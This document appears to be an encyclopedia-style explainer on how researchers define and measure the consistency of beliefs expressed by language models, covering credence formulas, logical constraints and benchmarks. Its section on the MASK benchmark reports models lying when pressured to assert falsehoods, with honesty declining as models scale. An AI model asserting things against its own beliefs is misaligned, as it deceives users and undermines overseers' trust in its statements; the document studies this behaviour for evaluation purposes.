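# Consistency and Coherence of Beliefs Expressed by Language Models

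## What does it mean for a model's beliefs to be consistent?

Language models sometimes give answers that contradict each other. A model may say that Oslo is in Norway when asked directly, then include it in a list of Swedish cities. Researchers call this a failure of consistency, but they have not settled on one definition of the word, according to *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2019 to 2025. Two meanings are common. A set of answers is consistent if all of them could be true together, and a model is consistent if it gives the same answer to questions that mean the same thing.

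### How a model produces an answer

Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. In his example, the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to "dog" after the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

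The picking step, known as sampling, is why one prompt can yield different answers. Suppose that after "Oslo is a city in" a model gives 80% to "Norway" and 15% to "Sweden". About 15% of runs will then produce "Sweden", even though the model is the same each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. According to Novikova's survey, high temperatures can make a model look more inconsistent than it is, because they bring out tokens that would rarely appear in normal use.

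A model's answer depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the many numbers that determine the network's predictions. They are set in training, stay fixed afterwards, and carry what the model learned from its training text, such as that Oslo is in Norway. The context is the text the model is currently given, including the question, the earlier conversation and any document the user has pasted in. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore distinguish a model (a set of weights) from an instance (the weights plus a particular context). In a conversation about a novel that moves Oslo to Sweden, "Sweden" can be the right answer, and it does not conflict with "Norway" in another conversation. Two answers are worth comparing only if nothing in their contexts justifies a difference between them.

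Models also differ in how developers trained them. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow "Is Oslo in Norway?" with a second quiz question instead of a reply. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests and answer as an assistant. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference affects whether anyone should expect consistency at all. A base model is trained to match text from the internet, which contains contradictions, so a faithful copy would contain them too. They argue that it makes sense to require coherence only once further training rewards truthfulness, since the truth contains no contradictions. One can doubt the argument because, as they concede, human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. It is still a good reason to check which kind of model a result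 concerns.

Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are also sampled, so a model can reason differently each time it is asked the same question. Smolin and Wilder measured the effect by prompting Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about cases. They sampled several lines of reasoning per case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from which line of reasoning the model had written.

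### Three ways to read a belief

Whether a language model believes anything in the way a person does is disputed. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, cautions that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Most consistency research uses a weaker sense of "belief". Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "maximally bland" sense of the word, in which attributing beliefs is justified when it helps predict behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when asked about P. In this behavioural sense, a belief is a disposition to assert or deny a claim however the question is phrased, and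 it implies nothing about an inner mental state.

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it and take the sampled answer. Asking the same question many times can also indicate how strong the belief is, since nineteen "yes" answers out of twenty suggest a stronger belief than eleven. A credence is the strength of a belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

A second method skips the sampling and looks at the token probabilities directly. Hofweber and colleagues proposed a formula for it. After the prompt "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every way of assenting ("yes", "sure") to get as(p), and the probability of every way of dissenting to get ds(p). The credence is then

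cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent excludes replies that express neither. If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.25 to remarks about being only an AI, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8.

The third method is to ask the model how likely the claim is. The number it writes is sampled text and need not match the probabilities the network computes for "yes" and "no".

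A model's stated confidence often does not match the token probability of its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. Neither measure is fixed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's token probability again, changing only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated, meaning closer to the share of answers that were right.

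A model's stated confidence can also conflict with what it does when points are at stake. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or above. They also let the models choose between answering, which scored +1 if right and −2 if wrong, and passing, which scored 0. With a chance p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so it is better than passing whenever p exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed confidence of 90 or more.

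These were small models of an older generation, and the most capable models appear more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They then checked how well a model's replies to some prompts predicted its replies to others. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined. For weak models, it was much less predictive. A finding about consistency therefore needs to state how the model's beliefs were measured, especially for small models.

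### The constraints on a single fact

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the example claim that Oslo is in Norway, which can illustrate every kind of constraint that researchers test.

A model with consistent beliefs should give answers that agree when asked equivalent questions. "Is Oslo in Norway?", "Which country is Oslo in?" and a French translation of either are all about the same fact. Researchers test consistency either by rewording a question or by repeating it exactly. The two tests can give different results because repeating a question measures only the randomness of sampling.

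The claim that Oslo is in Norway is also logically linked to claims that are not paraphrases of it. A model that accepts it should deny that Oslo is outside Norway and that Oslo is in Sweden. If the model also believes that Norway is in Europe, it should believe that Oslo is in Europe, since the first two claims entail the third (whenever they are true, it must be true). If it accepts "if a street is in Oslo, it is in Norway", it should accept the contrapositive, "if a street is not in Norway, it is not in Oslo". If it believes that Oslo is in the same country as Bergen, it should believe that Bergen is in the same country as Oslo. A model should also avoid linking claims that are logically unrelated. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a viper's being a vertebrate entails that it has a brain but does not determine whether it is venomous, so a model that changes its mind about whether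 a viper is a vertebrate should update its belief about the brain but not its belief about the venom.

A graded version of the same rules applies to credences. The credence that Oslo is in Norway and the credence that it is not should add up to 1. The credences for Norway and Sweden should add up to at most 1, and the credence for Europe should be no lower than the one for Norway. A set of credences is coherent if one probability distribution could produce all of them. Credences of 0.9 for Norway and 0.3 for Sweden are incoherent because they add up to 1.2. Hofweber's formula does not guarantee coherence. It makes assent and dissent add up to 1 within one question, but "Is Oslo in Norway?" and "Is Oslo outside Norway?" are separate prompts with their own token probabilities, and only the model's training can make the resulting credences coherent.

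Beliefs should also be consistent over time. If a user replies "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, the model should keep its answer, because the reply contains no new evidence. Dies and colleagues add that two beliefs of equal strength can differ in how easily they change. A model may be as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, yet still treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible. They score a belief by supposing, one at a time, that each other claim the model does not reject is true, and counting how often the belief survives. They do this with classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, so the score is not a purely behavioural measure. Across 12 models, beliefs about the locations of cities survived most often (a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medical indications). Among beliefs of similar strength, those with low scores changed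 more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model-subject pairs.

A model should still change its answers in response to real evidence. If the user pastes in an atlas page, a model that was unsure should become more confident in Norway, but a page about fishing quotas should not affect its confidence. This constraint is in tension with the previous one, and a model can fail either by changing its answer when a user merely insists or by ignoring the atlas.

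### Consistency, truth and ignorance

None of these constraints mentions whether Oslo really is in Norway. A model that puts it in Sweden, every time and in every wording, passes the test of equivalent questions perfectly. The name for this is a self-consistent error. With a question and its negation, four outcomes are possible:

| "Is Oslo in Norway?" | "Is Oslo outside Norway?" | The pair is | The first answer is |
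|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | consistent | true |
| No | Yes | consistent | false |
| Yes | Yes | inconsistent | true |
| No | No | inconsistent | false |

Each inconsistent pair contains exactly one false answer, so inconsistency proves that the model has made an error, and a tester can detect the inconsistency without knowing any geography. Consistency doesn't prove that the answers are right, because both answers in a consistent pair can be wrong. The third row also shows that a test made up of single questions would give full marks to a model that agrees with whatever anyone suggests.

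A model may give contradictory answers because it doesn't know the answer, rather than because its beliefs contradict each other. It could consistently reply "I don't know" to both questions, but many tests allow only yes or no, so it has to guess. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.5 that Oslo is in Norway and 0.5 that it is in Sweden, and another has a credence of 0.9 for each. The first is ignorant but coherent, while the second contradicts itself. If each model says yes with a probability equal to its credence, and is asked each question once in separate conversations, the first will say yes to both 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and the second 81% of the time. A single pair of answers therefore can't distinguish the two models, but repeated sampling can.

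Some methods treat ignorance as a separate category. Dies and colleagues sort claims into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treat every reply as a noisy measurement of one underlying credence. If a single number per case predicts the held-out replies, the variation among them is mostly noise. For the most capable models they tested, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often.

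### Why a test for lying needs a belief

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes truthfulness, a match between statements and the world, from honesty, a match between statements and beliefs. Someone who sincerely says that Oslo is in Sweden is mistaken but not dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty is "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

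In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) check whether a model's answers are consistent before they attribute a belief to it. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it. They first give the model a reason to assert something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers disagree or show no knowledge, they record "no belief" and do not count the model's statement under pressure as a lie. Of the 30 models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models built with more computing power tended to be accurate more often (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honest less often (−0.60).

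The second correlation, an apparent decline in honesty, may arise partly because larger models have more stable beliefs that a lie could contradict. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so every "no belief" result is scored as not lying, and Ren and colleagues also found that smaller models fail the consistency check more often.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their formula infers a model's credence from its answers, which don't reveal what it believes if it can answer against its beliefs. The benchmark addresses this by asking the model neutral questions, without pressure. This works as long as the model has no reason to lie in reply. If it told the same lie there too, the benchmark would classify it as consistent and honest but mistaken.

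## How is consistency measured?

Researchers measure a model's consistency by asking it several related questions and counting how often its answers are compatible. The main measures define compatibility differently, and a model can score well on some of them without having consistent beliefs.

### Pairwise agreement

Suppose a model answers the same question n times, or answers n rewordings of it. This gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and pairwise agreement is the share that match:

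agreement = matching pairs / (n(n − 1)/2).

Ten answers make 45 pairs. If nine are "Norway" and one is "Sweden", 36 pairs match and agreement is 0.8. If the answers split five and five, only 20 pairs match and agreement is 0.44.

With longer answers, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 63 questions and averaged a text-similarity score over the 45 pairs of responses to each question. High similarity does not guarantee agreement, because "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Norway" share almost every word. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) instead groups answers by meaning, placing two in the same group if each entails the other. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing,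 0.47 bits when they split nine to one between two meanings, and 1 bit when they split evenly. Counting the groups would give two for both splits.

A stricter score counts a question as consistent only if all of a model's answers to it match. By that standard, the models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) were consistent on about 70 to 85% of questions when the wording changed. Adding more rewordings can lower this score but not raise it, so scores from studies with different numbers of rewordings aren't comparable.

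All these scores reward repetition. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets full marks, and self-consistent errors count as successes.

### Set-level consistency

Set-level consistency applies to questions that are linked but not equivalent:

set-level consistency = sets in which every answer meets the constraint / all sets.

The constraint can require the answers to be compatible with each other or to all be correct. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) test for compatibility in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files, each containing premises, such as the rules of a scheduling problem, and five to eight linked questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them, or unknown. A logic program then checks whether the premises, the statements labeled "entailed", and the negations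 of those labeled "contradicted" could all be true together. Statements labeled "unknown" are left out of the check.

Checking answers two at a time misses contradictions that appear only among three or more statements, as Song, Son and Lee (2025) point out in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*. For example, any two of the statements "Oslo is in the same country as Bergen", "Bergen is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Norway" can be true together, but all three can't.

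A model could pass the compatibility test by answering "unknown" every time. Salla and colleagues checked for this when they tested a repair method that raised set-level consistency from 0.56 to 0.94, and found that "unknown" stayed at 17 to 19% of answers. But *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes answer "unknown" even when the premises settle the question. Asking about the negation as well doesn't reveal this error, because the negation of an unknown claim is also unknown.

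*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, such as a contrapositive or a double negation. A family counts as consistent only if all five answers match the answer key. The score therefore measures joint accuracy, and a model that gives the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions counts as inconsistent.

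The choice of criterion can greatly affect measured consistency. GPT-5.4, with reasoning effort set to high, answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of CRTBench's 250 questions about quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"), and was wrong every time. Its consistency on those question families was 20%, compared with 92% without reasoning. Under Salla's criterion, those 119 answers would not commit the model to any claim, so they could not contradict anything.

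Both criteria also treat a set with one bad answer the same as a set with five. Salla and colleagues therefore also report a revision cost, the number of commitments that would have to change to make a set consistent.

### Rejected consequences

Another measure counts how often a model accepts some premises but rejects what follows from them:

rejection rate = cases where it accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion / cases where it accepts the premises.

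The failure rate is calculated only over cases where the model accepts the premises. A model that doesn't know that Norway is in Europe is not inconsistent for failing to conclude that Oslo is. Suppose a model accepts the premises in 60 of 100 cases and rejects the conclusion in 12 of those. Its failure rate is 20%, but dividing by all 100 cases would give 12%. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 3,200 sets, asking about premises and conclusions in separate queries. It found failure rates from 17% to 58%, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning.

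A model that always says yes accepts every conclusion, so it gets a perfect rejection rate of zero. A fair test therefore needs questions whose correct answer is no. Some models have come close to always saying yes. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an older model, Llama 2 70B, that answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

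| Measure | A model that always says "yes" | A model that always says "unknown" | A model with a coherent false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | full marks | full marks | full marks |
| Set-level, answers compatible | fails if the set includes a negation | full marks | full marks, unless the premises rule the belief out |
| Set-level, answers all correct | fails if any correct answer is "no" | fails unless "unknown" is correct | fails |
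| Rejection rate | full marks | no score, as it accepts no premises | full marks |

These measures all count answers. For credences, researchers can also measure how large an incoherence is, for instance by how much a bettor could win by exploiting it.

### What can distort the scores

If a model answers "Norway" 80% of the time and "Sweden" 20% of the time, two answers to the same prompt will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) because of random sampling. A study of how rewording affects answers therefore needs a baseline in which the prompt stays the same. Subramaniam included a baseline of this kind in *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, which tested four models on 120 pairs of related questions. Subramaniam varied the system prompt (the standing instructions) and whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Contradictions were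 about twice as common when these settings differed between the two questions as when they stayed the same, so about half of the contradictions found with different settings would have appeared anyway.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but it also hides how uncertain the model was. A model that assigns 51% to "yes" then gives the same answer as one that assigns 99%. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that scores based on agreement vary considerably from run to run when only a few samples are taken.

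Misread answers can also look like inconsistency. Gu and Chen asked for one of three fixed answers, and their program could read all but 5 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1,750 replies and every reply from the other models. Free text is harder to score. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, accept an answer if either it or the reference answer contains the other, so "York" would be accepted for "New York". They leave refusals out of their accuracy figures and report them separately.

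If a rewording changes the meaning of a question, a different answer is not a contradiction. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) warn in *Is This Your Final Answer?* that paraphrases written by language models can change the meaning, for example by swapping two names while keeping nearly all the words. Gu and Chen checked their rewordings by hand, but some are still debatable. In one, "Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground made wet?". In another, it becomes "Is the ground not wet?" and the expected answer is "no", although in everyday English "no" can also mean "no, it isn't wet".

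### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

Getting several answers right is harder than getting one right, so a set-level score will usually be lower than accuracy on single questions. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which groups 1,904 questions into 493 sets of logically linked questions covering six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. The most consistent of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of sets. Across all the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between accuracy and consistency ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

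Much of GPT-4.1's gap could arise because a set counts as right only if every answer in it is right. The average set has 3.86 questions (1,904/493). If errors fell at random, a model that answers 83% of questions correctly would get about 49% of sets wholly right (0.83^3.86, own calculation).

The meaning of GPT-4.1's 46.7% score depends on the criterion for consistency, which the benchmark's abstract does not define. If every answer in a set must be correct, 46.7% is roughly what random errors would produce. The score would still be informative, because a model with a coherent but mistaken view would tend to make several errors in the same set, which would leave more sets fully correct. If all of GPT-4.1's errors fell in sets that it got completely wrong, about 83% of sets would be fully correct. If the answers only have to be compatible, random errors should leave more than 49% of sets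 consistent, since some wrong answers are compatible with the others. In that case, 46.7% would mean more contradiction than chance predicts.

Random errors can't explain the largest gaps under either criterion. For a model with accuracy p, random errors would produce a gap of at most p − p^3.86, which is never more than about 46 points (own calculation). A gap of 57 points requires errors to fall in more sets than they would by chance. This could happen if most sets contained one type of question that the model usually gets wrong.

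CRTBench shows how much the difficulty of particular questions affects a consistency score. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it answered all five versions of a question correctly in only 60.3% of families. It got both the base question and its contrapositive right 72.4% of the time, and both the base question and its double negation right 84.6% of the time. Its average accuracy over the five versions was about 91%, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 62% of families right (0.91⁵, own calculation), which is close to the actual score. The model does contradict itself, but only the separate rates for each rewording show where.

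### Does consistency predict truth?

Consistency is a useful sign of truth only if models repeat their right answers and vary their wrong ones. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes this as a standard. It places a model's earlier answer among similar alternatives in several multiple-choice questions and counts how often the model picks it again. A reliable model should do so often when the answer was right and rarely when it was wrong, so self-consistent errors count against it.

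A model that always gives the same correct answer can still change it when given misleading context. Xu and colleagues tested this on 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as a Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other agents agreeing on Palis.

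Xu and colleagues proposed a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB) to predict which answers would survive. It combines how often a model is right about a fact (p*) with how often it is right about m neighbouring facts (p₁ to pₘ), such as consequences of the correct answer:

NCB = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

The second part is a geometric mean, so a model that is always wrong about one neighbour scores zero. They built a dataset of 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each, and tested four open models on the facts that each had answered correctly in every sample. In the tests, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed a wrong candidate, or a document of varying authority did so. The table compares the 35% of facts with the highest NCB and the 35% with the lowest, after interference from other agents:

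| Model | Fall in accuracy, high NCB | Fall in accuracy, low NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Repeated sampling could not have separated these groups, because the model had answered correctly every time in both. But the drops are much smaller than in the first experiment, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of interference. NCB also requires an answer key, because it is based on whether neighbouring answers are correct rather than whether they are compatible. The result may therefore simply mean that models are harder to mislead on subjects they know well.

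Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), the measure that Wu and colleagues propose, needs no answer key. They sample 30 answers to a question, then 30 more with an irrelevant sentence on a related topic placed in front. For instance, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace follows a sentence about tourists at a castle. C3 compares the two distributions of answers:

C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original, answers with added context),

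where D is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. They compared C3 with agreement among repeated samples, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's own stated confidence. The scores below, averaged over 16 models, give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence |
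|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on every benchmark, but its lead over repeated sampling was modest, between 0.015 and 0.079. Its lead was larger on calibration for SimpleQA, where the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.166, compared with 0.393 for repeated sampling and 0.778 for stated confidence. Unlike repeated sampling, C3 misses inconsistency that is the same with and without the extra sentence. A model that splits its answers evenly between Norway and Sweden in both cases gets a perfect score by definition, because the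 two distributions are identical.

On the statistics questions, all four methods performed about as well as guessing. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models tended to get wrong consistently, with or without the extra sentence in the prompt.

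## Do models respect negation, conjunction and implication?

Words such as "not", "and" and "if" connect the truth of one claim to the truth of others. A model's answers can all be true together only if they follow the rules for these words. The table gives the main rules for two claims, P and Q. For example, P could be "Oslo is in Norway", which is true, and Q could be "Norway is in the European Union", which is false.

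| Rule | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|
| Negation | gives opposite answers to P and "not P" |
| Conjunction | accepts "P and Q" exactly when it accepts both P and Q |
| Disjunction | accepts "P or Q" exactly when it accepts at least one of them |
| Implication | does not deny Q if it accepts both P and "if P then Q" |
| Contraposition | gives the same answer to "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" |

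These rules assume a definite yes or no to every claim. The rules for "and" and "or" are less strict under uncertainty. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed can accept "heads or tails" without accepting either half. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten unrelated claims should be only about 35% sure that all ten are true (0.9¹⁰), so they can reasonably accept each claim and still doubt the conjunction.

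The rules also don't determine which answer to change. A model that accepts P and "if P then Q" but denies Q can become consistent by accepting Q, giving up P, or giving up the conditional.

### Contradictions and missed consequences

Avoiding contradictions is easier than believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, which philosophers call logical closure. No finite reasoner can achieve closure, because every belief has infinitely many consequences. For example, "Oslo is in Norway" entails "Oslo is in Norway or Lima is in Peru", and one can keep adding claims with "or" forever. Other consequences are hard to find, such as the many theorems that follow from the axioms of arithmetic but that nobody has proved yet.

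A fairer requirement is that a model not deny a consequence of its beliefs when asked about it. A model that accepts P and "if P then Q" misses a consequence if it answers "I don't know" about Q, but it contradicts itself if it answers "no".

No model can reasonably be expected even to avoid contradictions in a large enough set of beliefs. Twenty unrelated claims can be true or false in about a million combinations (2²⁰), each further claim doubles that number, and no known method quickly finds every hidden contradiction. Researchers therefore test small sets of claims with obvious links, where a failure is harder to excuse.

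### Early tests of negation

Some of the first tests used sentences with a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added words like "not" to such sentences and checked whether a model's top prediction changed. BERT-large, a model trained to predict missing words, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group of facts, about 20,000 from Wikidata, it chose the same top word with and without the negation 45.0% of the time. One version of ELMo, an earlier model, did so 89.4% of the time.

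These models had only learned to predict text and had to fill the blank with something, so a repeated word is weak evidence that a model believed both sentences. Kassner and Schütze also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If the training text said that someone was good, BERT should have been able to infer that the person was not bad. Its precision was 0.9 on sentences from its training text but only 0.2 on new ones. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly, which shows that it could learn negation but had not learned it from predicting text. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary training text.

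A broader test followed three years later. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, divided consistency into semantic (the same answer to texts with the same meaning), factual and logical. They split logical consistency into four types:

- **Negational:** the answer changes when the meaning is reversed.
- **Symmetric:** the answer stays the same when two inputs swap places, if their order doesn't matter.
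- **Transitive:** the answers respect chains, such as "if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C".
- **Additive:** two texts that get the same label separately also get it when joined together.

Jang and colleagues trained 14 models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, on standard language tasks and then altered the test questions. In one task, a model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. When the researchers reversed the meaning of one sentence in a matching pair, the models gave the same answer as before in 25% to 91% of cases.

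On another task, SNLI, the same kind of change produced inconsistent answers in only 5% to 30% of cases. In SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Almost 68% of the training examples with a negation in the second sentence had the label "contradiction", so a model could do well by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Jang and colleagues concluded that cues like this mattered more than the design of the model.

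The results for transitivity also depended on the task. When models had correctly judged the two relations that together imply a third, they violated transitivity 2.5% to 10.4% of the time on SNLI and 45% to 53% of the time on a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The second range is about what guessing between two answers would produce.

### Conjunctions and chains of facts

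Chat models let researchers ask about compound claims directly. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4o on claims built from databases of facts. They asked a model about P, about Q and about "P and Q", then checked whether the third answer followed from the first two. They did the same for "or". The models were often inconsistent, particularly on more complex claims.

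Their main negation test replaces part of a fact instead of adding "not", so "Oslo is in Norway" becomes "Oslo is in Sweden". This avoids awkward sentences, but the new claims aren't logical negations, because both versions can be false. For example, a model can consistently deny both "Lima is in Norway" and "Lima is in Sweden".

A useless model can also satisfy the conjunction rule. A model that answers "true" to everything labels P, Q and "P and Q" all true, as the rule requires. In the results of Ghosh and colleagues, answering this way gives a consistency of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.25. We would expect that accuracy if P and Q were independent and each true half the time, since both would then be true in a quarter of cases.

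Their closest test of implication uses the law of syllogism, under which P implies R if P implies Q and Q implies R. Orderings have the same structure, because if A came before B and B before C, then A came before C. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on timelines and maps. For a timeline of 20 items, they asked about every pair in both orders, 380 questions in all, and drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be arranged in a line so that every arrow points forward. If the model answers that A came before B, B before C and C before A, the arrows form a loop, and at least one must point backward.

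The inconsistency score is the number of backward arrows in the best line-up divided by 190, the largest that number can be. Finding the best line-up is computationally hard, so Lin and colleagues used an approximate method that can overstate the inconsistency. A model that gives the same reply every time satisfies the conjunction rule but does badly on this score. If it always answered "before", half of its 380 arrows would point backward in any line-up, and its inconsistency score would be 100%.

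| Model | Inconsistency on three timelines |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% to 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% to 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.7% to 14.7% |
| Five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters | 23.2% to 83.7% |

GPT-4o was perfectly consistent about the relative positions of 20 American cities. Llama 3 8B had an inconsistency of 82.2% on east and west but 25.5% on north and south. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to the cities' negative longitudes, since many models made mistakes when comparing numbers like −82 and −91.

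In other tests, the prompt supplied the facts, so there was only one right set of answers and the score is an error rate. When GPT-4o was given the coordinates of every place on an invented map, it made no mistakes. When it was given only each place's position relative to the previous one, and so had to add up a chain of steps, it got about 72% of the relations wrong. o4-mini's error rate on the same task was at most 3.2%. In a family tree of 11 people, DeepSeek-R1 got 9.8% of the relations wrong and inferred that one person was both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

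Once the answers are in a graph, a program can also repair them by reversing the arrows that point the wrong way. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes how other researchers use logic solvers to repair answers.

### CRTBench

Timelines and maps show that a model contradicts itself, but not which logical operation confused it. Gu and Chen designed CRTBench to find out, by changing one question in several controlled ways. The 350 families of five questions fall into seven categories of 50. One family starts from the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining. All five versions state that it is raining, and then differ as follows:

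| Version | Rule in the prompt | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | same as base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
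| Passive voice | same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

Some other categories restate claims using the quantifiers "all" and "some". Another applies De Morgan's laws, under which "not both P and Q" means the same as "not P or not Q".

Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. The table below gives the percentage of families in which a model answered both the base question and the changed version correctly, then the percentage in which it answered all five correctly.

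| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question alone | 98.6 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| De Morgan | 100 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Passive voice | 99.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Negation flip | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Quantifier rewrite | 90.0 | 83.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| Double negation | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
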